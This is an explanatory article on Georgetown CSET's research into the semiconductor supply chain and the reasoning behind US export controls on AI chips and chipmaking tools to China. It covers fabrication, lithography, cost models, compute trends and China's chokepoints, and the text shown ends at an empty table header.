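# CSET's semiconductor supply-chain research and the case for AI chip export controls

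## How AI chips are made, and what CSET set out to study

An AI chip is a processor specialised for machine-learning calculations. Companies train and run systems such as ChatGPT on many thousands of these chips at once. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Much of the reasoning behind those restrictions had already appeared in reports from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.

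The reports start from the fact that no country makes advanced chips alone. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimated how much of the value in the world's chip industry came from each country or region, using 2019 data and classifying firms by where they were headquartered. American firms contributed 39 percent, firms from Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea together contributed 53 percent, and Chinese firms contributed 6 percent.

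### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sold the H100 as its most advanced chip in 2024. To design such a chip, engineers first decide what it must do and turn those requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert the model into a physical layout of transistors (tiny switches) and wires. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms to avoid designing everything from scratch. American firms held 96 percent of the EDA market in 2019, and American and European firms held nearly all of the market for licensed blocks. Even Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, licensed designs for its own chips from Arm, a British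 firm under Japanese ownership.

Nvidia owns no chip factories, which the industry calls fabs. It sends its design files to a foundry, a fab that makes chips designed by other firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea are candidates to make Nvidia's most advanced products. TSMC is much larger than Samsung in this business. At the time of the CSET reports, it had 54 percent of the world market for foundry-made logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data.

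The fab starts with a wafer and a set of photomasks. The wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, and the photomasks are plates that carry the circuit pattern and work like stencils. The fab then builds up the chips in dozens of layers, repeating roughly the same cycle for each one. The table shows the steps of the cycle in order, with the suppliers that Khan and colleagues list for 2019.

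| Step | What happens | Main suppliers of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | A machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Resist coating | A machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film | Tokyo Electron and Screen (Japan) |
| Lithography | Light passes through a photomask and prints the pattern in the photoresist | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
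| Etching and cleaning | A machine carves the pattern into the film and washes away the leftover resist | American and Japanese firms |
| Ion implantation (in some layers) | A machine embeds atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
| Polishing | A machine flattens the surface for the next layer | American and Japanese firms |

Inspection tools, which the industry calls process control, check the wafer throughout. Any of the hundreds of steps a wafer goes through can introduce defects, and the cost of a chip depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a wafer without defects.

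Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, reported that six companies held 78 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Each already earned between 15 and 30 percent of its revenue in China.

Packaging follows fabrication. A machine cuts the wafer into separate chips, and the good ones get a protective casing and connections to the outside. This is the least demanding part of the business and the part where China is strongest; its contract packaging industry was the second largest in the world, after Taiwan's. AI chips process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they need a harder kind of packaging, in which the manufacturer places stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right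 beside the processor in the same package. TSMC does this for the H100 with a technique called CoWoS, placing six stacks around the processor, though most versions of the product use only five. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are the leading suppliers of HBM.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack in a data centre. Nvidia's current system, Vera Rubin, has 72 graphics processors (GPUs), each with eight stacks of HBM, in a rack the size of a large refrigerator. Nvidia announced on 1 December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that this is about 72,000 GPUs. Nvidia says a data centre with 100 megawatts of power holds about 40,000 of these GPUs.

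### Nodes and lithography

Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or node, in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means smaller transistors, so more fit in the same area and each calculation uses less electricity. Khan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that each new node roughly doubles transistor density. The first 7 nm chips arrived in 2018 and the first 5 nm chips in 2020. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, and companies use them differently. Intel's 10 nm chips, for example, were roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm chips. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia had designed its Rubin processors for TSMC's 3 nm process.

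The nodes a fab can reach depend mainly on its lithography tools. The figures below come from Khan and colleagues, so the second-to-last column stops at 5 nm, which was the newest node in production at the time.

| Type of lithography | Wavelength of light | Smallest node | Sellers in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 350 nm | Canon, ASML and others |
| KrF (deep ultraviolet) | 248 nm | 150 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon, SMEE (China) |
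| ArF dry (deep ultraviolet) | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon, SMEE (China) |
| ArF immersion (deep ultraviolet) | 193 nm | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | 5 nm | ASML |

Dry ArF and ArF immersion tools use the same light, yet one stops at 65 nm and the other goes down to 7 nm. The reason lies in the optics. The finest pattern that a tool can print in one exposure, measured as half the distance from one line to the next, is

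k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) expresses how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion tool has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and the water allows an NA of about 1.35. Dry tools stay below 1. The limit for immersion is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A fab can get past that limit by printing one layer in several passes with different masks, which is how immersion tools reach the 7 nm node. Each extra pass adds time, cost and chances for a defect.

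EUV tools have a smaller aperture, 0.33 in the standard model, but their wavelength is so short that the limit drops to about 10 nm. A fab can therefore print in one pass what would otherwise take several. The tools are much harder to build, however. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so they work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors. Each has about 100,000 parts, and Khan put the cost in 2019 at more than $100 million. ASML is the only company that sells EUV tools, and by the time of the CSET reports the Dutch government was already refusing to let it export them to China.

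### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It lists these goods, software and technical data in the Commerce Control List. Part of the list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which several dozen countries agree on what to control. Exporters must apply to BIS for a licence to send a listed item to any country its entry covers.

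Listed items can still be exported with a licence. Khan pointed out in 2019 that the list already covered lithography tools for features of 45 nm and below, but that officials often granted the licences. The effect of a listing therefore depends on the policy for judging applications. An exporter may well succeed under case-by-case review, whereas a presumption of denial means that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted, for instance, that crime-control equipment needed a licence for China but carried no such presumption.

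Controls of this kind apply to every buyer in a country, but BIS can also target particular buyers or uses. The Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, usually for a much wider range of goods and often with a presumption of denial. It includes Huawei and the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Separate rules cover military users and military uses in China. BIS can also ease controls for a trusted Chinese plant by approving it as a "validated end-user", which lets it import controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

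None of this would apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, since no American exports it. The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to such chips. If a foreign fab makes a chip with American tools or software, the United States can treat the chip as a product of American technology and require the fab to get a US licence before selling it to the buyers that the rule covers. Since hardly any advanced fab works without American tools, the rule can apply to almost all of them. The United States used it to stop foreign chipmakers from supplying Huawei. In CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, Barbe and Hunt warned that, over the long run, the rule gives foreign firms a reason to design American technology out of their products.

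Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, surveyed how these instruments applied to chips at the time. According to CSET's summary, the country-wide controls on China covered some lithography and deposition tools but did not cover etching tools, inspection tools, EDA software, or GPUs, the chips developers most often use to train AI. American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, largely because fewer of the tools were still controlled. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the October 2022 rules filled several of these gaps and added three foreign direct product rules.

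### CSET and its hardware reports

CSET opened in early 2019 at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and how they affect security. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy recommended a founding grant of $55 million over five years, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Saif Khan, who wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten reports below, later worked on semiconductors at the National Security Council and advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to his biography for CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*.

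The researchers chose hardware by elimination. Anyone can copy AI software, data and algorithms, which makes them poor targets for control, whereas chips are physical goods from a handful of factories. The reports divide the subject as follows:

- December 2019, Khan: which link in the supply chain most limits China's ability to make AI chips?
- April 2020, Khan and Mann, in CSET's *AI Chips*: why does advanced AI need specialised chips from the newest nodes?
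- April 2020, Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which the Brookings Institution published: can democracies keep China reliant on them for advanced chips, and what would that cost their toolmakers?
- October 2020, Khan: which chip technologies did the United States control for China, and how strictly?
- January 2021, Khan and colleagues: which countries lead in each part of the supply chain, and where is China weakest?
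- January 2021, Khan, in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*: what should the United States and its allies do with their lead?
- March 2021, Hunt, Khan and Peterson, in CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*: can China build its own chipmaking tools, and what would speed it up?
- January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*: how much longer can growth in computing power drive progress in AI?
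- May 2022, Barbe and Hunt, for CSET: are American toolmakers moving production abroad, and do export controls push them to?
- 2022, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, for CSET: how does the Chinese military get its AI chips?

### The argument in four premises

The case for controls that runs through these reports comes down to four premises, and a critic can attack each of them separately.

1. Advanced AI needs advanced chips. Khan and Mann held that it was virtually impossible to develop and deploy leading AI systems without the newest AI chips, because older ones cost too much to run and take too long.

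2. Advanced chips need a few foreign tools. China's fabs can reach the leading edge, Khan and Flynn wrote, only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands go on selling them equipment. CSET's word for an input of this sort, necessary for advanced chips and available only from the United States and its allies, is a chokepoint. EUV and ArF immersion lithography head the list.

3. China cannot soon replace those tools. Khan judged in 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Hunt, Khan and Peterson were a little more careful: catching up would be exceptionally difficult, but not impossible for a country with China's resources. Chinese firms still had less than 5 percent of their home market for lithography equipment in 2025, by Yole Group's estimate.

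4. So the suppliers can decide what China gets. If they withhold the tools, China has to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries can then sell to a phone company and refuse a weapons laboratory. They have to act together, however. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* names the Netherlands and Japan as the partners the United States needs for controls on tools, and South Korea and Taiwan for controls on chips. An American ban on its own products would leave ASML and Nikon free to sell the lithography machines that China most needs, unless Washington could stretch its own rules to cover them.

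## Why older chips were judged a poor substitute

Older chips can do every calculation that newer ones can, but they were judged a poor substitute because they cost more to use. According to CSET's summary of Khan and Mann's *AI Chips*, training a leading AI system could already take a month and cost $100 million in 2020, and older AI chips would have raised the overall cost at least tenfold.

*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) estimates two separate advantages of modern AI chips. The manufacturing advantage comes from smaller transistors, which made the newest chips at least 10 times more cost-effective over a three-year working life. The design advantage comes from doing many identical calculations at once, using less precise numbers and getting data from memory faster. Khan put this gain at 10 to 1,000 times over central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every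 computer. A country with old fabs loses only the manufacturing advantage, as long as its engineers can still design AI chips.

In its summary, CSET also equates an AI chip's thousandfold efficiency advantage over a CPU with 26 years of CPU progress under Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A thousandfold gain requires about ten doublings, or 20 years at that pace. The 26-year figure therefore assumes a doubling every 2.6 years, or growth of about 30 percent a year. That is plausible, since Moore's law has slowed, but the comparison is between AI chips and CPUs, so it doesn't show how old AI chips compare with new ones.

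### The cost model

To isolate the effect of the node, Khan and Mann priced one imaginary processor at several nodes. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives the inputs. At 5 nm the chip has the area of Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, which is 610 square millimetres and leaves room for 90.7 billion transistors. The number of transistors stays the same at every node, so the chip gets larger as the node gets older. The calculation then runs in four steps:

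1. Take the investment a fab needs to process one wafer a year, and count the part of it that wears off in 2020 as the equipment ages.
2. Add the foundry's other costs and its markup, which gives the price of a wafer.
3. Divide by the number of chips that a wafer yields, which gives the price of a chip.
4. Add the electricity the chip uses over its years of service.

The TechSpot article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reported the results of the first three steps. In the table below, the number of chips per wafer is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

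| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per wafer processed per year | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and markup | $2,990 | $4,498 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

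A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16 nm wafer, but it yields six times as many chips, so each chip is cheaper. Between 7 nm and 5 nm, the higher wafer price and the larger number of chips cancel out. TSMC has never confirmed the prices, and 3DTested warns that design costs vary so much between companies that the per-chip figures are rough.

The model also understates what older chips would cost a country that has to build its own fabs. For every node, it sets other costs and markup at three times the capital used up, so the price depends largely on the age of the equipment. By 2020 TSMC had been running its 16 nm lines for five years and had paid for most of them. A country building a 7 nm fab from scratch would be paying for new equipment. If that equipment lost value as fast as TSMC's new 5 nm equipment, the model would price the 7 nm chip at about $360 instead of $233,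 about 50% more than the 5 nm chip.

Electricity makes the larger difference. At the same speed, a 5 nm chip uses 30 percent less power than a 7 nm chip, so the 7 nm chip needs about 1.4 times the electricity for the same work. For older chips, *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit draws 2.3 times as much power at 12 nm as at 5 nm, and three times as much at 16 nm.

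### What a training run would cost

In January 2021, Khan's policy brief for CSET restated the comparison for officials choosing a threshold, the node at and below which the allies would withhold tools from China. Each multiple is for the chips still available to China under a given threshold. The last column applies that multiple to a training run that costs $10 million on 5 nm chips.

| Controls apply at | China is left with | Cost relative to 5 nm | Cost of the training run |
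|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | chips older than 45 nm | 25 times | $250 million |
| 28 nm and below | chips older than 28 nm | 13 times | $130 million |
| 16 nm and below | chips older than 16 nm | 5 times | $50 million |
| 5 nm and below | 7 nm chips and older | under 2 times | under $20 million |

A rich government could pay any of these sums for a single training run. But a laboratory does many runs and then has to operate the finished system for its users, and the multiple applies each time. With a fixed budget, a laboratory using chips older than 16 nm gets a fifth of the computing.

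The table also shows that the claimed tenfold penalty applies only to chips made with the technology of 2014 or earlier. Khan compared these with everything at 16 nm and below, four generations of chips that he counted as state of the art in 2020. Within those four generations the penalty is much smaller, and at 7 nm it is less than twofold.

Even these multiples may be too high for a buyer who pays market prices. The model uses the price a foundry would charge for the chip, a few hundred dollars, so three years of electricity is large by comparison. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That price covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit as well as the silicon. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a whole system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware of Colossus, a data centre of the American company xAI,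 at $7 billion and its power demand at 300 megawatts. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would cost about $550 million, or 8 percent of the price of the hardware. Even if the chips needed three times the power, the total bill would rise by only about 15 percent. The CSET multiples therefore fit a state that makes its own chips and supplies them near cost better than a company that buys from Nvidia.

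### What holds back a country at 7 nm

If the penalty per chip at 7 nm is small, controls that stop China there have to do harm in some other way, such as by limiting how many chips it can make. A 7 nm wafer yields 40 of the model's chips and a 5 nm wafer yields 71, so a fab at 7 nm has to process nearly 1.8 times as many wafers for the same computing power. Without EUV, the fab also needs extra passes for the finest layers, which occupy its lithography tools for longer. A country that cannot buy more of those tools can make only a limited number of chips, however much it is willing to spend.

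The model uses TSMC's prices, so its estimates apply to fabs with yields close to TSMC's. A less experienced fab with half that yield would get 20 working chips from each wafer instead of 40, doubling the cost of each chip to about $470. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has since made 7 nm chips, but its yield matters at least as much as the node.

Memory may matter more than either. *Defying Moore* tests how much better transistors help with AI work, and the answer depends on what the chip spends its time on. Some operations keep the calculating circuits busy, some wait for data from memory, and some are too small to fill the chip and depend on how quickly it responds. If c, b and l are the shares of running time that go to these three kinds, and C, B and L are the factors by which a new node speeds each of them up, the whole job runs faster by

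1 / (c/C + b/B + l/L)

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the article sets C at 14.5, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs 2.2 times as fast. It sets B at 1, because a designer can attach the same high-bandwidth memory to a chip at either node. For a language model, it sets c at 0.64 and l at 0.10, which leaves 0.26 for b. With L at about 2.6, the middle of the article's assumptions, the speedup is 1 / (0.044 + 0.26 + 0.038), or 2.9. Three generations of better transistors therefore make the job about three times faster, whereas the traditional reading of Moore's law implies eight times. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the speedup is only 1.45 times.

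The article checks the formula against two real Nvidia GPUs, the V100 and the newer A100. The formula predicts that the A100 will run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and a recommendation system 1.8 times as fast. The measured figures are 2.1 and 1.2, so if anything the formula overstates the value of new hardware. The article also describes a simulated 12 nm design, Galileo, that outperforms the A100 and the H100. This is weaker evidence against the CSET premise, because a firm with access to 3 nm could build a similar design on that process too.

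The small gain from 7 nm to 3 nm also depends on both sides having equally fast memory. In the example above, the 3 nm chip spends three-quarters of its running time waiting for memory. A country cut off from the best high-bandwidth memory would therefore lose far more than it would from using an older node alone.

The model compares nodes at one moment in 2020, but a country held at 7 nm would fall further behind as others moved to newer nodes. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, performance per dollar across all AI chips sold grew by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, a buyer limited to one year's chips would, after five years, pay about seven times as much as other buyers for the same computing. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 for 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

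Smaller transistors account for only part of this. *Defying Moore* puts the gain from 12 nm to 5 nm at 2.6 times for language models, a small fraction of the 200-fold gain. Most of the rest must come from better design, less precise arithmetic, faster memory and more silicon in each product. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that Nvidia's gains have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Chinese designers can copy some of these improvements at 7 nm, but not all, and China is short of the extra silicon and memory that some of them need.

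### Linking many weaker chips

Developers train large AI systems on many chips networked together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the power of each chip matters little where buyers can network chips in similar ways, because they can add chips until the cluster is as powerful as they want. IFP estimates that with the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's flagship B300, Chinese laboratories could build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. Grunewald and Phenicie attribute about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into a training run, to the use of more chips, 33 percent to longer training and only 27 percent to better chips.

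Adding chips creates overhead because they have to exchange results. In the simplest arrangement, each processor holds a full copy of the AI model and works on its own slice of the data, and the processors periodically combine their results. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so engineers also have to split the model itself. Lohn and Musser describe how this worked for Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Each copy took up 280 GPUs. The engineers distributed its layers over 35 servers and split every layer across the eight GPUs in a server. With weaker chips that have less memory, engineers have to split the model into more pieces, and more data has to cross the network.

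Suppose a training run takes 100 days, with the chips spending 80 days calculating and 20 exchanging data. Doubling the number of chips cuts the calculating to 40 days. If the exchange still takes 20, the run lasts 60 days, so twice the hardware makes training only 1.7 times as fast. The 20 days are realistic, since *Defying Moore* cites a finding that a perfect network for pooling results would make training 10 to 40 percent faster. Faster links and switches can recover some of the lost speed, but they cost money and use power.

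Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. A system that matched Colossus would need about 430 megawatts with 7 nm chips, or about 700 with 12 nm chips, instead of 300, not counting any extra networking. A government with spare generating capacity may accept that. Huawei's AI chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, so it sells large systems that combine many of them. This approach requires a large supply of chips, so it works much better against a limit on chip performance than against a limit on the number of chips.

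### A forecast that growth would stop

All of this matters only as long as AI developers keep using more computing power, and Lohn and Musser doubted that they could. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser projected what training would cost if that trend continued. They measured computing in petaFLOPS-days, where one is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second, and each cost about $450 at the rental price of Google's AI chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had needed 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about $1.65 million worth. If the trend held, the largest training run would need a million by the end of 2021, at more than $450 million. Its cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023 and US gross domestic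 product in June 2026. Even if the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027.

They saw three limits, the first being money and the second the supply of chips. By the end of 2025, a single training run on the trend line would have occupied every AI processor in every data centre for three years. The third limit was data traffic between processors, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and that progress would then depend more on skilled researchers and better algorithms. If so, withholding chips would achieve less than was assumed in the first premise.

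The trend did break, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described slower growth in the computing behind the largest models from the start of the 2020s. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. The old trend line had reached roughly 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.2 million petaFLOPS-days, at the end of 2021, about five years earlier.

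Demand for chips did not weaken, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and Colossus had 200,000 in 2024, so engineers handled the traffic between processors far better than Lohn and Musser expected. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, reported in May that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects that year, most of it for AI. It also found that chip manufacturing was becoming the binding limit on growth. A supplier's refusal to sell does more harm when chips are scarce. Lohn and Musser were right about the trend line and about the need to worry over chip supply, but their advice to put less weight on computing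 power has held up poorly.

### Algorithms against computing power

A better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer calculations, so it can make up for a worse chip. Lohn and Musser thought this effect was too small to replace growth in computing. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system, by a factor of 25, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold.

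More recent estimates give algorithms a larger role. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Chips improve much more slowly, with performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year by Epoch AI's estimate. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms could offset a doubled computing cost in about five months, a fivefold cost in about eleven months, and the 25-fold cost of chips older than 45 nm in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers some further support. The best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That was a change of method, although such models also use a great deal of computing each time they run.

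CSET's own *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* later questioned whether computing power is the main bottleneck for AI and whether it is as convenient a tool for governments as many assume. It cites a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, among other work. Kaplan goes further on the first point in a December 2026 post, attributing recent growth in what AI models can do mainly to algorithmic progress.

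While a laboratory with older chips spends months catching up through better algorithms, its rivals also advance. A laboratory with the newest chips can adopt the same algorithms, or keep its own secret, and so benefit from both better chips and better algorithms. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and a laboratory whose computing costs five times as much can afford only a fifth as many on the same budget.

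## Which chipmaking tools China could not replace, and for how long

A fab needs dozens of kinds of machine, and China's position varies greatly among them. To find the ones China could not do without, Khan and colleagues at CSET recorded the size of each type's world market in 2019, the leading firms and the Chinese share of sales, mostly with figures from the market research firm VLSI Research. They then graded China's capability in each type as high, moderate, low or minimal. They counted a type of tool as a chokepoint if China's grade was low or minimal and only the United States and its allies made the advanced versions.

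The grades mattered because market shares alone can mislead. The United States was the only producer of machines that mark wafers with identification codes, but that market was worth about $500,000 a year, and other countries could easily learn to build such simple machines. Chinese firms had under 3 percent of the market for tools that etch insulating materials, yet TSMC was already using tools from one of them, AMEC, to make 7 nm and 5 nm chips.

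According to a footnote in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the best candidates for a chokepoint that is hard to get around are expensive physical goods that are difficult to steal or copy. Making them takes know-how that engineers learn on the job, and few firms supply them because entering the business costs so much.

For each chokepoint, Khan then listed the smallest group of countries that could cut China off if all of them refused to sell. The table gives some of these groups, with market figures from Khan and colleagues.

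| Tool | World market in 2019 | Chinese share | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | $3.1 billion | 0% | Netherlands |
| ArF immersion scanners | $5.8 billion | 0% | Netherlands, Japan |
| Resist processing for EUV and immersion | $2.1 billion (all types) | 0.7% (all types) | Japan |
| Atomic layer etching | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 0% | United States, Japan, United Kingdom |
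| Advanced ion implanters | About $1 billion (all types) | Under 2% (all types) | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
| Photomask inspection and repair | $0.9 billion | 0% | United States, Japan, Germany |
| Rapid thermal processing | $0.6 billion | 0% | United States, Japan, South Korea |

These groups are minimums, and Khan would have preferred every producing country to join. They also reflect which countries made the tools at the time. When the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign firms began building satellites for the customers that American firms could no longer serve. In the same way, if three countries restricted a tool, firms in a fourth could start making it, and that country would then need to join too.

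### Immersion scanners and atomic layer etching

ASML and Nikon made every ArF immersion scanner sold in 2019, so the United States had none of its own to withhold, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan could cut China off alone. If ASML stopped selling to them, Chinese fabs could order from Nikon. Nikon also had more reason to accept the orders, since it earned 28 percent of its revenue in China, compared with 15 percent for ASML.

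Japan had a second source of leverage, however, in the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop and bake the pattern after exposure. Japanese firms were the only important suppliers of the versions that work with immersion and EUV scanners. The Chinese firm Kingsemi made these machines for older kinds of lithography and promised immersion and EUV versions by 2022.

Atomic layer etching removes material roughly one layer of atoms at a time. Chipmakers use it for the smallest features at nodes below 10 nm, and Khan and colleagues thought it might become necessary for the next generation of transistors. American, Japanese and British firms all sold these tools, so all three governments would have to agree to export controls. The United States could offer to restrict its own firms first.

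China was much closer to replacing atomic layer etching tools than immersion scanners. AMEC's ordinary etching tools were perhaps the most advanced chipmaking tools that any Chinese firm sold, and Khan and colleagues thought the company was probably already working on atomic layer etching. The United States had dropped dry etching tools, which etch with gases, from its control list in 2016 because Chinese firms could make them. China's best lithography scanner was a 90 nm machine that no Chinese fab was using for mass production. Atomic layer etching tools and immersion scanners both met CSET's definition of a chokepoint, but a control on scanners would probably stay effective much longer.

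### Why lithography ranked first

Khan and colleagues called lithography China's top chokepoint. EUV and immersion scanners are the only machines that can print advanced chip patterns finely and quickly enough for mass production. They are also the most expensive tools in a fab and account for a growing share of its costs. EUV scanners reduce the number of other steps a fab needs, so a fab without them has to do more etching and deposition.

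The alternatives to advanced scanners are poor. Electron-beam tools can draw equally fine patterns, but they draw directly on the wafer, without a photomask, which is far too slow for large numbers of chips. Fabs use them mainly to make photomasks. Imprint lithography stamps the pattern from a template, which could be fast, but it produced too many defects to compete.

Lithography tools are also specific to certain nodes, whereas many etching and deposition tools work at several nodes. Restricting lithography scanners is therefore the most precise way for a government to stop China at a given node. A fab that cannot get the scanner has little reason to buy the rest of the production line.

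Political scientists had already described this kind of power. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut off its rivals, which they called the chokepoint effect. They also expected the targets to look for ways around the hubs, as China has tried to do.

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe asked which goods governments should treat as strategic instead of leaving to the market. One of their answers was goods for which a country depends on a rival and has no ready substitute. Khan cited them on a narrower point, that China's demand for chips hardly depends on whether the chips come from home or abroad. If that is right, a China without advanced fabs will import advanced chips rather than do without them. Exporting countries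 can have a say over how China uses the chips only if China imports them.

### At least a decade

In January 2021, Khan estimated that China would not have commercial EUV tools for at least a decade and might never have them. Khan acknowledged that a surprise was possible and that the timing depended on what China, the United States and its allies did.

The estimate rested largely on the gap between a prototype and a machine that a fab can use. A working scanner has to expose many wafers with few errors and at low cost, which can take years to achieve after the first prototype. SMEE, the Shanghai company at the centre of China's lithography effort, planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion scanner in 2021 or 2022. Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading machines. Fabs were using SMEE's existing tools for packaging, which is less demanding.

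China also had to replace many kinds of tools at once, and it was not spending much on them. Of an initial $12.7 billion in state funding, 65 percent had gone to fabs, 17 percent to chip designers and only 8 percent to equipment and materials combined. Meanwhile, foreign toolmakers had patents and experienced engineers, and they sold to the world's best fabs, which told them what to fix.

Hunt, Khan and Peterson looked more closely at what could shorten the wait. In CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, they named five accelerants:

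- Components: a toolmaker that can import lasers, light sources and optics does not have to develop them itself.
- Subsidies: China would probably spend billions of dollars on its toolmakers over five years, more than the young industry could use efficiently.
- Copied designs: Chinese firms could take foreign machines apart or steal the plans. Former ASML employees had already passed company secrets to XTAL, a Chinese lithography firm.
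- Returning engineers: about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few went back, but those who did brought skills that no document contains and often got top jobs.
- Cooperation with fabs: a new tool needs years of testing in a working fab, and Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding fabs willing to do it.

Money was already plentiful, so the other four were more likely to limit progress. Hunt and colleagues wanted the allies to restrict components, technical data and the tools themselves, and to screen Chinese investments in foreign toolmakers. They wanted looser rules for Chinese engineers working in the United States, so that the engineers would stay.

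### What Chinese toolmakers sold by 2024

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which CSET published in July 2025, compared market shares in 2019 and 2024 using data from the research firm TechInsights. Chinese firms had gained market share in several kinds of tool but hardly any in lithography. The shares below are of the world market. Where CSET gives only the change, the 2019 figure is the 2024 share minus the gain.

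| Tools | Chinese share in 2019 | Chinese share in 2024 | Largest supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
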